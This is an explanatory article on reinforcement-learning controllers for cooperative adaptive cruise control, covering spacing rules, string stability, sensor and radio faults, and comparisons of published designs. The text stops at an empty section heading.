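# Reinforcement learning for cooperative adaptive cruise control, and how it fails when sensors or communication fail

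## What is cooperative adaptive cruise control, and what can go wrong with its data?

Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) automatically controls the speed of a car or truck as it follows the vehicle ahead, using both its own sensors and radio messages from other vehicles. It extends adaptive cruise control (ACC), now common on production cars, which keeps a set gap using on-board sensors alone. Vehicles with CACC can follow one another more closely than vehicles with ACC because a radio message can report braking almost as soon as it begins. A line of vehicles under this coordinated control is called a platoon. Closer spacing lets a lane carry more traffic, and trucks that drive in each other's slipstream burn less fuel.

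Engineers have usually derived CACC controllers from a mathematical model of the vehicle. Since about 2011, researchers have also trained them, mostly in simulation, by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. Both kinds depend on data that may be late, wrong or missing, and a car 18 metres behind another at motorway speed has little room for error.

### Sensors, messages and the spacing rule

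*Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bavalatti, Kangralkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical ACC system. Radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) or cameras track the vehicle ahead, an electronic control unit computes a response, and actuators work the throttle and brakes. These sensors measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and its speed, but not its acceleration. The control unit can estimate acceleration from successive speed readings, but the estimate comes late and magnifies any noise in the readings.

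CACC fills this gap with vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages, short radio broadcasts in which a vehicle reports its position, speed and acceleration several times a second. Milanés, Shladover and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations*, built such a system into four production Infiniti cars with factory-installed lidar-based ACC, so they could compare ACC and CACC on public roads.

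Both systems usually follow the same spacing rule:

desired gap = standstill distance + time gap × speed

The standstill distance is the few metres that remain between stopped vehicles. The time gap, which many papers call the time headway, is the rest of the distance divided by the follower's speed. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a time gap of 1.5 seconds is 45 metres and one of 0.6 seconds is 18 metres, plus the standstill distance. Drivers of the Infinitis could choose 1.1, 1.6 or 2.2 seconds under ACC and 0.6, 0.9 or 1.1 seconds under CACC. In theory, if every car has the system and each car and its standstill distance take up 7 metres, a lane moving at 30 m/s carries about 2,100 cars an hour at 1.5 seconds and about 4,300 at 0.6 seconds.

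A constant distance at all speeds would let vehicles follow even more closely, but this spacing is hard to keep stable. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) proposes a version that briefly relaxes the distance when a vehicle speeds up or slows down, and compares it with a very small time gap. Most work on CACC, including most work on learned controllers, uses the time-gap rule.

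### A linear control law

The simplest CACC controllers add up a few weighted terms. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway*, and Vegamoor, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings*, both use a law of this form:

u = kₚ · (g − d − h·v) + kᵥ · (v₀ − v) + kₐ · a₀

Here u is the acceleration the controller commands, g the measured gap, d the standstill distance, h the time gap and v the car's own speed. The speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead are v₀ and a₀. The first term corrects an error in the gap, and the second matches the two speeds. The third, the feedforward term, responds to the acceleration transmitted by the vehicle ahead before the gap or the speeds have had time to change. The gains kₚ, kᵥ and kₐ set how strongly each term counts.

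Early in an emergency stop, most of the follower's command comes from the third term, which uses data received by radio. In one simulation, Vegamoor and colleagues used gains of 0.8, 1 and 0.4 and had the lead vehicle brake at 9 m/s². When the braking starts, the gap is still correct and the speeds still match, so the radio term supplies the first follower's whole command of −3.6 m/s². A tenth of a second later, if the follower has not yet begun to slow, the speeds differ by 0.9 m/s and the gap has shrunk by 4.5 centimetres. The first two terms now add just under 1 m/s² of braking, and the radio term still supplies about four fifths of the command. *Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments* similarly puts this feedforward term's share at up to roughly 80% of the total control action.

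Setting kₐ to zero turns the formula into an ACC law, so a car that loses its radio link still has a working controller. But this controller reacts later, and the car is still following at a gap chosen for faster reactions.

Suppose two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, but the second starts braking later. By the time both have stopped, the gap between them has shrunk by the distance the second car covered during the delay. At 30 m/s, that is 3 metres for every tenth of a second. With a time gap of 0.6 seconds, the second car can therefore start braking up to 0.6 seconds late before the pair begin to use up the standstill distance. The gap shrinks further if the second car has weaker brakes. If the car in front can decelerate at 8 m/s² and the one behind at only 7, the follower needs another 8 metres to stop from 30 m/s.

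### String stability

A platoon can also fail after only a slight slowdown at the front. If each vehicle reacts a little more strongly than the one ahead of it, the slowdown becomes sharp by the time it reaches the back. A platoon has string stability if a disturbance shrinks, or at least does not grow, as it passes from front to back.

The standard definition of string stability uses frequencies. Any disturbance is a sum of slow and fast oscillations. Under a linear law, each oscillation is multiplied by a ratio that depends only on its frequency as it passes to the next vehicle, and the platoon is string stable if that ratio is at most 1 at every frequency. Ma and colleagues compare the spacing errors of successive vehicles; other researchers compare speeds or positions. The ratio compounds along the platoon. At a ratio of 1.1, a disturbance grows by only 10% from one vehicle to the next,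 but over ten vehicles it grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so a 2 m/s dip in speed at the front becomes a dip of more than 5 m/s. At a ratio of 0.9, about a third of the disturbance is left after ten vehicles.

The second definition uses motion recorded over time. A vehicle's acceleration energy is the sum of its squared accelerations over the whole run. If the ratio of this energy to that of the vehicle ahead is at most 1, the disturbance has not grown. An amplitude ratio of 1.1 corresponds to an energy ratio of 1.21, so some authors take the square root to put both tests on one scale. A neural network is not linear and has no fixed ratio for each frequency, so anyone testing a learned controller will usually use a measurement of this kind. The result holds for the manoeuvre tested, and a different manoeuvre may give a different result.

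*An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) applies a time-domain criterion to a simulated platoon on US06, a standard speed profile that represents aggressive driving. The criterion's measure rose from vehicle to vehicle with a time gap of 0.2 seconds, but not with gaps above 0.4 seconds.

Neither definition rules out a crash, because both concern the energy of a disturbance, whereas a collision depends on the single largest error. Vegamoor and colleagues proved that if a linear platoon passes the frequency test and the leader's manoeuvre ends in finite time, the largest error stays within a limit that does not depend on the number of vehicles, but that limit may exceed the gap. They also simulated 10,000 emergency stops each for ACC and CACC, with six vehicles, a 1-second time gap, perfect communication and braking abilities drawn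 at random. Identical vehicles would have been string stable under either system at that gap, but with unequal brakes some platoons crashed. Crashes were fewer and less severe with CACC.

### Why a gap that suits CACC may not suit ACC

The shortest string-stable gap depends on how slowly the vehicle responds. Engines and brakes take time to deliver the acceleration that a controller commands, and Vegamoor and colleagues put this lag at 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for passenger cars. If τ is the longest possible lag, Ma and colleagues proved that some choice of gains gives string stability whenever the time gap exceeds 2τ for ACC, or 2τ/(1 + kₐ) for CACC. Here kₐ is the gain on the predecessor's acceleration, and it must stay below 1, or some fast oscillations grow as they pass down the line. In this analysis, acceleration data from one predecessor can therefore at most halve the minimum gap.

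With τ at 0.5 seconds and kₐ at 0.5, the limits are 1 second for ACC and 0.67 seconds for CACC. Ma and colleagues simulated ten followers at 25 m/s, and their results matched the formula. CACC damped the disturbance at 0.7 seconds and amplified it at 0.6, while ACC damped it at 1.2 seconds and amplified it at 0.9. Data from three predecessors lowered the limit to 0.31 seconds.

Without the radio term, the platoon with a 0.7-second gap is no longer string stable. If kₐ is set to zero and the other gains keep the values Ma and colleagues used, their formula gives a ratio that peaks at about 1.045, for oscillations with a period of around half a minute. Such an oscillation grows by about 55% over ten vehicles. Vegamoor and colleagues calculated that losing only some of the messages raises the minimum gap for string stability by less than losing all of them.

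These limits vary widely between vehicles and controllers. *Platoon Stability and Safety Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2017) reports minimum gaps of 2.10 seconds for ACC and 0.28 seconds for CACC, a sevenfold difference, whereas Ma and colleagues report a factor of 1.5. A car that drops from CACC to ACC might therefore need a slightly longer gap or one several times longer, depending on the vehicle and its controller.

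Tests on real cars support the concern about ACC. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) drove seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers for more than 1,200 miles, fitted a car-following model to each and found all seven string unstable. They then lined up seven identical cars behind a leader. A 6 mph disturbance at the front grew to 25 mph by the end of the line, where the last car's ACC switched itself off. That is average growth of about 23% per car.

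*Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) reports the same result from two 2019 test-track campaigns, with five commercial ACC cars in Sweden and ten in Hungary. Human drivers did better than ACC in those tests, with 87.5% of their estimated ratios below 1. However, *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) cites several experiments in which human drivers also amplified disturbances, and describes the field results on whether ACC helps as contradictory. There is less doubt that many production systems are unstable, and *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), a paper on predicting how platoons move, still treats this instability as an open problem that CACC is meant to ease.

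Milanés and colleagues made the most direct comparison. With factory ACC set to a 1.1-second gap, the lead Infiniti braked at 0.1 g (a tenth of the acceleration of gravity) and the fourth car braked at 0.3 g. With CACC at 0.6 seconds, the fourth car braked more gently than the first. This improvement cannot be attributed to radio alone, because the factory ACC was a separate design, not their CACC controller with the messages removed. Their CACC used data from both the lead car and the car directly ahead. Almost no messages were lost during the tests, so the result shows how CACC performs when communication is nearly perfect.

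### Faults in the data

The linear law makes it easy to see what each kind of fault does. The examples below use the gains from Vegamoor and colleagues' emergency stop. They assume a car travelling at 30 m/s with a time gap of 0.6 seconds, and leave out the standstill distance.

| Fault | What the controller receives | Effect under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Lost message | No value for the predecessor's acceleration | The radio term drops out, or the controller reuses the last value |
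| Late message | A true value that is out of date | With a delay of 0.3 s, a predecessor braking at 5 m/s² has already lost 1.5 m/s when the radio term responds |
| Noisy reading | Values scattered around the true one | A gap error of 0.5 m changes the command by 0.4 m/s², so the ride becomes jerky |
| Biased reading | Values wrong by a constant amount | If the sensor reads 3 m too long, the car settles at 15 m instead of 18 m |
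| Frozen reading | The same old value again and again | The gap appears steady while the real one closes |
| Missing reading | No gap or relative speed | Only the radio term is left |
| Falsified data | A plausible value that an attacker has chosen | A constant false report of 5 m/s² adds 2 m/s² to the command at first, and the car settles 2.5 m too close |

Messages are lost mainly because vehicles share a radio channel. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* how this happens under IEEE 802.11p, a radio standard for vehicles. Simultaneous transmissions interfere with each other, so vehicles compete for a turn to send. If a vehicle doesn't get a turn before its next message is ready, it discards the old one. Two vehicles too far apart to detect each other may also transmit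 at once and garble both signals for a receiver between them, which engineers call the hidden-node problem. Loss therefore gets worse in dense traffic, where a platoon has the most reason to keep its gaps short.

Distance is a less important cause of message loss. Wang and colleagues assume that vehicles in a platoon are close enough to receive anything a neighbour manages to send. *Platoon Stability and Safety Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* adds two other causes: fading, in which reflected copies of a signal partly cancel it, and jamming, in which an attacker floods the channel with noise. Losses often come in bursts, because the interference that destroys one message tends to last long enough to destroy the next.

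The same competition for the channel also delays messages, because they have to wait in a queue to be sent. Processing at both ends adds more delay. The receiver can calculate how old a message is if the sender timestamps it and the two clocks agree.

Faulty measurements have more varied causes. Bavalatti and colleagues list rain, fog and strong sun as causes of false readings, and dirt, snow or debris on the sensor as causes of delayed or incorrect responses. They add that ACC detects stationary objects poorly on hills and in curves. Every sensor has some random noise, even in good weather. A worn tyre can cause a bias because it has a smaller circumference than a new one, so a speed sensor that counts wheel turns reads slightly high. Satellite positions can be off by metres when the signal bounces off buildings. Readings freeze when a software fault or an overloaded data bus leaves the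 last value in memory and the control unit keeps using it.

Falsified data require an attacker, who might broadcast false messages, take over the computer of a vehicle in the platoon, or feed a satellite receiver a counterfeit signal. Digital signatures block messages from unauthorized senders, but not false values signed by a legitimate vehicle, whether the values were falsified deliberately or came from a broken accelerometer. Those two cases look the same to the car behind, and a sensor fault in one vehicle can reach the next in a message that arrives on time and intact.

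How easily a car can detect a fault matters as much as how large the fault is. A missing message is obvious, but a biased range reading looks like any other, so the car can only catch it by comparing it with something else, such as the position in the predecessor's messages.

### Falling back to ACC

A fallback is a simpler mode that the car switches to when data are missing or appear unreliable. *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons* describes an ordered set of operating modes, from full platooning down through CACC to ACC, in which the car always uses the best mode that its working equipment allows.

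Switching from CACC to ACC takes time because ACC needs a longer gap. At 30 m/s, increasing the gap from 0.6 to 1.1 seconds adds 15 metres, which takes about 15 seconds if the car travels 1 m/s slower than the car ahead. Until then, the car is using ACC at a distance meant for CACC. Braking harder would open the gap sooner, but it would send a new disturbance to the vehicles behind.

Deciding when to fall back is also difficult. Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann point out that communication errors are usually transient, so a car may declare a link dead too early. If it falls back at every lost message, its gap will keep stretching and shrinking. If it waits, it may spend the first second of an emergency stop acting on an old value. Wang and colleagues describe both outcomes for controllers that assume a fixed pattern of links. These controllers either drop to ACC or execute a wrong command.

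### The basic terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed formula with a function that a computer adjusts by trial and error. The state is everything that affects what happens next. For a platoon, this means the position, speed and acceleration of every vehicle and the lag in its engine and brakes. At each step, perhaps ten times a second, the controller picks an action, which here is an acceleration command. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A designer might subtract a little from the reward for an error in the gap, a little more for harsh acceleration and a great deal for a collision.

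A policy is the function that turns inputs into actions. The linear law above is a policy with three adjustable numbers. A learned policy is usually a neural network with thousands of them or more, and training gradually changes these numbers to increase the total reward over a whole drive. The network tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to higher totals more likely. Nobody tells the network the correct acceleration at any moment, so the reward is the only statement of what the designer wants. If the designer gave no weight to avoiding the amplification of disturbances, a policy can amplify them and still score well on average.

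Early in training a policy drives badly and crashes often, so researchers train it in simulation. This is cheap and safe, but the policy only gets practice with what the simulator contains. If every simulated message arrives on time, nothing in training discourages the policy from relying heavily on the transmitted acceleration, and training may well encourage it. With the linear law, researchers can work out the effect of a false value from the gains, as in the table. They can't do this with a large network, so they mostly find out how it responds to bad data by running it.

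Another difficulty is that the policy receives only part of the state, which engineers call partial observation. Its observation typically includes the car's own speed, the gap, the relative speed and any data received by radio, but usually not the lag in the car's brakes or the intention of the driver in front. Faults remove more information. Suppose a car's latest reading shows a steady gap and no new message has arrived. The car in front may be cruising, or it may have begun to brake a twentieth of a second ago and its message was lost. These situations call for different actions, but a policy that uses only the present observation must give the same command in both. Past observations and actions can help distinguish such cases, so researchers often supply them as extra inputs.

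## How are learned controllers trained, and how well do they work when nothing fails?

Training a CACC policy requires choosing its inputs, what its output controls, how to reward its driving, and how the car in front behaves during training. These choices also determine how much the policy depends on the radio. Most of the main designs assume that the sensors work and that every message arrives immediately.

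### Inputs and outputs

A typical policy receives the car's speed and acceleration, the gap and the relative speed, which the car can measure itself. In *Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, Jiang, Choi and Sun (2024) give each car these four numbers and messages from its neighbours. Designers usually rescale the inputs first. In *Model-based deep reinforcement learning for CACC in mixed-autonomy vehicle platoons*, Chu and Kalabić (2019) also clip extreme values, so with a target speed of 15 m/s their network receives the same input for every speed above 25 m/s. Clipping limits the effect of an extreme reading, but it also removes real differences between high speeds.

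The controllers' outputs vary more. Desjardins and Chaib-draa (2011), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control: A Reinforcement Learning Approach*, trained a simulated car to choose between braking, accelerating and keeping its speed. Chu and Kalabić credit them with the first CACC controller trained by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy directly, but say its coarse set of actions made it oscillate. With only these three actions, a car that needs to brake slightly has to alternate between braking too hard and not braking at all.

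A network can instead command any acceleration within the car's limits. Chu and Kalabić tried this in a simulated platoon of eight cars, four of them human-driven, and training never settled. They did better when the network adjusted a standard car-following model. In the optimal velocity model, a driver aims for a speed that depends on the gap:

u = α · (V(g) − v) + β · (v₀ − v)

Here α and β are gains, V(g) is the target speed for gap g, and the other symbols mean the same as in the linear law. V(g) rises from zero at 5 metres to 30 m/s at the full-speed gap, which Chu and Kalabić's network sets for each automated car. If the full-speed gap is 35 metres, a car with a 20-metre gap has a target speed of 15 m/s. Raising the full-speed gap to 60 metres lowers that target to about 5 m/s, and the car brakes.

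*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020) fixes the full-speed gap at 35 metres and lets the network choose two gains, α and β, each either 0 or 0.5, ten times a second. The network in *Communication-Efficient MARL for Platoon Stability and Energy-efficiency Co-optimization* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also picks these two gains from a short list.

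Choosing only the gains limits how a controller can use radio data. Suppose a car is cruising at 15 m/s with a 20-metre gap when the car ahead starts to brake. At that instant V(g) equals v and the two cars' speeds match, so the formula gives zero acceleration whatever gains the network picks. Even if radio data reports the braking at once, the car cannot respond until the speeds or the gap have changed. The radio term in the linear law avoids this limitation, as does the output that Jiang and colleagues use, which is a correction added directly to the acceleration from a standard model.

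### Rewards

Most reward functions penalize squared errors. Chu and colleagues subtract (g − 20)² + (v − v*)² + 0.1u² from each car's reward at every step, where v* is the target speed. They also subtract a penalty that grows as the gap shrinks below 10 metres, and 1,000 for a crash. Hua and colleagues also penalize the power that the electric motor draws, and report energy savings of up to 5.8%.

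Jiang and colleagues instead use a weighted sum of three terms:

- The gap term is highest at a preferred headway (the gap divided by the car's own speed) and falls off on both sides.
- The safety term is ln(TTC/4) when the time to collision (TTC) is 4 seconds or less, and zero otherwise. A TTC of 2 seconds scores −0.69 and a TTC of 1 second −1.39.
- The comfort term subtracts the square of the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, after dividing it by the car's range of acceleration.

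None of these terms mentions string stability. If the policy damps disturbances, it does so as a by-product of smooth driving.

If the penalty for crashing is too small relative to the other penalties, a policy can score better by crashing. Chu and Kalabić start every drive with the first car 60 metres too far back, which incurs a penalty of 450 per step until it catches up. A crash incurs a penalty of 1,000 and ends the run. Their finished policy averaged −20.59 over 600 steps, about −12,400 in total, while a policy that crashed after four seconds would have scored about −10,000. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, narrows this difference but doesn't remove it. The car-following model makes such a crash hard to produce, but a network that commands acceleration directly could easily cause one. That may be one reason the direct version never settled.

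### Actor and critic

Chu and Kalabić, Jiang and colleagues, and Lei, Liu and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Aided Platoon Control Relying on V2X Information*, 2022) all build on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates Q(o, a), the total discounted future reward if the car takes action a after observation o and then follows the policy. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, commonly 0.99, for each step into the future. With γ = 0.99 and the 0.2-second steps that Chu and Kalabić use, a penalty 20 seconds ahead counts 37% as much as the same penalty now.

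During training, the actor proposes an action and the program adds random noise so that the car tries alternatives. The simulator returns a reward r and the next observation o′. The program stores each such experience in a buffer and repeatedly draws a random batch from it, 128 at a time in the experiments of Lei and colleagues. For each batch it computes a target and makes two updates:

target: y = r + γ · Q(o′, π(o′))

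critic: reduce the average of (y − Q(o, a))²

actor: move θ in the direction of the average of ∂Q/∂a · ∂π/∂θ, taken at a = π(o)

Here π(o) is the actor's action and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in its network. Suppose the critic predicted −38 for some action, the car then received a reward of −0.5, and the critic's estimate for the next moment is −40. The target is −0.5 + 0.99 × (−40) = −40.1, so the prediction was 2.1 too high and training lowers it. The actor's update shifts the policy toward slightly harder or softer braking, whichever raises the critic's estimate. Because the actor learns from these estimates, their accuracy limits how good the policy can become.

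DDPG calculates the target from slowly changing copies of the two networks, because a target that jumped at every update would make training unstable. Jiang and colleagues also test TD3, a later variant that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to guard against overestimation.

How the lead vehicle drives during training limits what any of these methods can learn. Chu and Kalabić trained and tested on a single manoeuvre, in which the platoon catches up with the vehicle ahead. Chu and colleagues used two, catching up and slowing down, with random starting conditions. Lei and colleagues gave the leader random commands for ten seconds and trained a separate actor and critic for each of the 100 time steps, so the policy fits a drive of exactly that length. Jiang and colleagues used recorded human driving, which is more varied but still limited to what the recorded drivers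 did.

### Several cars learning at once

In a platoon, each car's training changes the conditions for the others. After a follower has learned how its predecessor brakes, the next update changes how the predecessor brakes. A common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution, as in MADDPG, the multi-agent version of DDPG. The critic can use the observations and actions of every car in the simulator, but only the actor runs on the road, with its own car's data and whatever the neighbours send.

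Chu and colleagues also use platoon-wide information only in training, and argue that collecting it while driving would increase delays and failures. Chu and Kalabić take that risk with a single controller that runs in the cloud. It receives the state of all the automated cars and of any human-driven car within 40 metres of one, and sends each automated car its setting. If a human-driven car is out of range, the controller receives zeros in place of that car's state.

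Designers must also decide whether to reward each car individually or give all cars their average reward. With a shared average, it is hard to work out whether any one car's braking helped. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Peake, McCalmon and colleagues, 2020) compared the two options in simulation. With individual rewards, the cars learned faster and completed more drives without a crash. With a shared reward, they tended to brake more and took longer to arrive.

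Chu and colleagues allow intermediate weightings by multiplying the reward of a car d places away by αᵈ, where this α is a separate number between 0 and 1. At 0.8, the reward of a car three places away counts for about half as much as the car's own. In their slow-down task, the best value was 0.8 or 0.9 for policies without learned messages and 1 for policies with them, presumably because a car can only help distant cars if it knows something about them.

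### Does more radio data help?

Chu and colleagues developed NeurComm, a protocol in which cars learn what to send each other. Each car sends its neighbours its measurements, the probabilities it gave to each action at the last step, and the contents of its network's memory. The receiving car's network combines these with its own data. Training adjusts both the sending and receiving networks, so the messages can come to carry whatever information improves driving. Information from farther away is relayed from car to car, and each relay adds 0.1 seconds of delay.

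NeurComm was the best of the three protocols with learned messages, but FPrint, a simpler method that shares only action probabilities, beat it in both CACC tasks. Over 50 test drives with eight cars, FPrint averaged −57.8 against −94.6 for NeurComm in the catch-up task, and −697.9 against −934.7 in the slow-down task. Chu and colleagues suggest that delayed information may not help when cars have to react quickly. The gains-only output may also have mattered, since it prevents a car from braking in anticipation. Even the best policies had trouble damping disturbances along the platoon.

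Peake and colleagues got a more favourable result in a much cruder simulation. Their cars move along a road of 20 or 30 cells, choose among four actions and try to stay three cells apart. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in this distance, in cells, when each car has its own reward.

| Communication | 3 cars | 5 cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Everything to everyone | 1.10 | 0.96 |
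| Learned choice of what to send | 0.54 | 0.69 |

In the three-car platoon, full broadcasting performed slightly worse than no communication. Peake and colleagues found that the last car reacted abruptly to the leader's braking, even though it did not yet need to. These figures come from the best of five training runs for each method, so they reflect what each method can achieve more than how it usually performs.

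Lei and colleagues studied this question most carefully, varying the inputs while keeping the rest of the design fixed. With one follower, the average reward over five training runs was −1.930 without radio and −1.908 with the predecessor's acceleration. Adding the predecessor's latest command raised it to −1.884, which is 2.4% better than without radio. The gain from the predecessor's acceleration is smaller than the spread between runs, and the policy without radio did better in one of the five runs.

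They then simulated five followers with a time gap of 0.3 seconds and changed only what the fourth one received.

| Data the fourth follower receives | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Acceleration and command of the car ahead | −0.1179 |
| The same, plus that car's gap and speed errors | −0.1184 |
| The same as the first row, plus the leader's acceleration and command | −0.1152 |
| The same as the first row, plus the second car ahead | −0.1087 |
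| The same as the first row, plus the second car ahead and the leader | −0.1119 |
| All cars ahead | −0.1040 |
| All cars ahead and behind | −0.1082 |

Data from all the cars ahead improved the reward by 12%, and data from the second car ahead alone provided about two thirds of that gain. Adding some inputs made the result worse. Lei and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, more information never makes the best possible policy worse. But a trained network isn't the best possible policy, because each extra input makes the function harder to learn, and information of little value doesn't help enough to make up for that.

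The benefit of radio in all these experiments depends on optimistic assumptions about the channel. Peake and colleagues note that most earlier reinforcement-learning research on automated driving assumed full communication, and later designs mostly kept that assumption for training.

| Design | What the cars exchange | What the design assumes about the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and Kalabić | States and settings, through a cloud controller | A 40-metre range between cars and an update every 0.2 s, with no loss or delay |
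| Chu and colleagues | Measurements, action probabilities and network memory | Neighbours always receive messages; relayed data are 0.1 s older per relay |
| Peake and colleagues | Learned messages or full broadcasts | No disruption during training |
| Lei and colleagues | States and commands of cars ahead | A command arrives before the next car decides, within the same 0.1 s step |
| Jiang and colleagues | Learned messages in both directions | Messages pass along the whole platoon within one 0.1 s step |
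| Hua and colleagues | Data from the cars directly ahead and behind | Limited capacity, so the design compresses what the cars share |

### The design of Jiang, Choi and Sun

Jiang and colleagues start from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for how people follow other cars. With their settings it reads:

a = 3 · [1 − (v/33.3)⁴ − (s*/g)²], where s* = 2 + 1.5v + v·Δv/4.9

Here s* is the gap the driver wants, in metres, and Δv is the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead. The first two terms in the square brackets make the car accelerate towards 33.3 m/s (120 km/h), and the third makes it brake when the gap is shorter than s*. At 10 m/s with equal speeds, s* is 17 metres. If the gap is 17 metres, the car holds its speed. If the car then starts closing at 2 m/s, s* rises to about 21 metres and the car brakes at about 1.6 m/s².

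The network adds its correction to this value, so a correction of +0.5 would reduce the braking to 1.1 m/s². Jiang and colleagues argue that the base model sets a lower bound on performance. Adding the two values doesn't guarantee such a bound, because a large enough positive correction would cancel the braking.

The messages travel in two sweeps. The last car encodes its four measurements into a message and sends it to the car ahead, which combines it with its own measurements and passes the result on:

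Fᵢ = f_F(oᵢ, Fᵢ₊₁)

Car 1 is at the front, oᵢ is what car i measures and f_F is a neural network. Once this sweep reaches the first car, a second one runs back down the platoon:

Bᵢ = f_B(Fᵢ, Bᵢ₋₁)

The network f_B also produces car i's correction, so each car's action can depend on the measurements of every other car. Because all cars use the same two networks, the platoon can change length without retraining. The critic has its own pair of message networks, used only during training.

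All these messages carry the same time index, so in a platoon of ten, the last car's action depends on nine transmissions forward and nine back within one 0.1-second step, which leaves 5.6 milliseconds for each. Production vehicles broadcasting several times a second could not do this. Because the messages form a chain, one lost message would also cut off information from every car beyond the break.

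Jiang and colleagues used 1,400 car-following trajectories recorded on the I-80 freeway in California on 13 April 2005, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Each trajectory supplied the motion of a lead vehicle, which ten simulated cars followed. In the results below, "CA" marks a method with the communication module, and Krauss is another conventional formula, which computes a safe speed. The damping ratio is the square root of a follower's acceleration energy divided by the leader's, and lower is better.

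| Controller | Damping ratio | TTC below 4 s (count) | TTC below 1.5 s (count) | Speed (m/s) | Headway (s) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.667 | 201.6 | 78.7 | 8.756 | 1.795 | 0.515 |
| Krauss | 0.623 | 239.6 | 66.2 | 7.958 | 1.988 | 0.453 |
| DDPG | 0.546 | 280.6 | 117.2 | 9.819 | 1.720 | 0.481 |
| CA-DDPG | 0.498 | 106.3 | 61.2 | 10.256 | 1.517 | 0.381 |
| TD3 | 0.568 | 213.5 | 99.8 | 9.716 | 1.707 | 0.452 |
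| CA-TD3 | 0.465 | 113.7 | 55.1 | 9.939 | 1.412 | 0.316 |
| MADDPG | 0.492 | 298.6 | 86.6 | 9.365 | 1.546 | 0.369 |

Adding communication to DDPG cut the number of moments with a TTC below 4 seconds by 62% and those below 1.5 seconds by 48%, while the cars drove faster and closer together. Communication improved TD3 in the same way, so the benefit isn't specific to one training method. The DDPG comparison is confounded because the plain policy trained with a single follower and the communicating one with ten. But MADDPG also trained with ten cars and still had the most moments below 4 seconds, so training in a platoon does not by itself explain the improvement.

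The results for the plain DDPG controller, which drives without radio data, are more worrying. It damped oscillations better than IDM alone (0.546 against 0.667), but its TTC fell below 4 seconds more often (280.6 times against 201.6). The learned correction therefore made an ordinary car-following model smoother but less safe.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper's two tables give different results for the ten-car DDPG test. The second table lists a speed of 9.365 m/s, with TTC counts of 239.6 below 4 seconds and 66.2 below 1.5 seconds. That speed is identical to MADDPG's in the first table, and both counts are identical to Krauss's, which suggests a copying mistake. The text gives DDPG's speed as 9.819 m/s, as the first table does. In both tables, DDPG has more moments below 4 seconds than IDM. It also has more below 1.5 seconds in the first table, but fewer in the second.

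Three limits apply to the comparison as a whole:

- Neither conventional baseline uses radio, so the results do not show that learned CACC beats a well-tuned linear CACC law. Direct contests with strong conventional controllers are uncommon in this literature, though Lin, McPhee and Azad (2021) compared DDPG with model predictive control, which plans ahead using an explicit vehicle model.
- The cars averaged about 10 m/s (36 km/h), the pace of congested traffic.
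- The headways of 1.4 to 1.5 seconds are ordinary for ACC and far longer than the 0.6 seconds that Milanés and colleagues drove on public roads.

The same doubt about spacing applies to the work of Chu and Kalabić and to that of Chu and colleagues, where the target of 20 metres at 15 m/s equals 1.3 seconds of travel. Lei and colleagues are the exception, with 0.3 seconds.

### Why a high average can hide danger

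Smoothness and safety can conflict. When a follower changes speed less than the car ahead, the gap between them grows or shrinks. If the follower also keeps a smaller gap and drives faster, as DDPG did compared with IDM, it more often ends up near the car ahead while still closing on it. The damping ratio doesn't measure this, because it compares accelerations, not distance. MADDPG shows the same pattern more strongly, with the second-lowest jerk and damping ratio in the table but the most moments with a TTC below 4 seconds.

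The reward penalizes danger, but a brief near miss has little effect on the average over a drive. If the TTC stays at 1 second for half a second of a 60-second drive, that is 5 of 600 steps. With a weight of 1, the safety term contributes 5 × (−1.39), or about −7, which averages to −0.012 per step. A policy with this near miss gets the same total reward as one without it if it gains 0.012 per step by holding a slightly better headway. Jiang and colleagues' reward has no separate penalty for a crash.

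The rarity of dangerous moments is also a problem in training. If one stored step in 1,000 is dangerous, about seven in eight random batches of 128 contain no dangerous steps, so the critic is rarely trained on the moments that matter most. A large crash penalty helps, but it also makes scores erratic, which is why Chu and colleagues observed a large spread in their CACC scores. One crash can then outweigh many small differences in driving, so a gap between two average scores may reflect a few crashes or generally worse control. Counts of low time to collision (TTC), such as those published by Jiang and colleagues, are more informative than either the reward or the damping ratio.

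### Designs of 2025 and 2026

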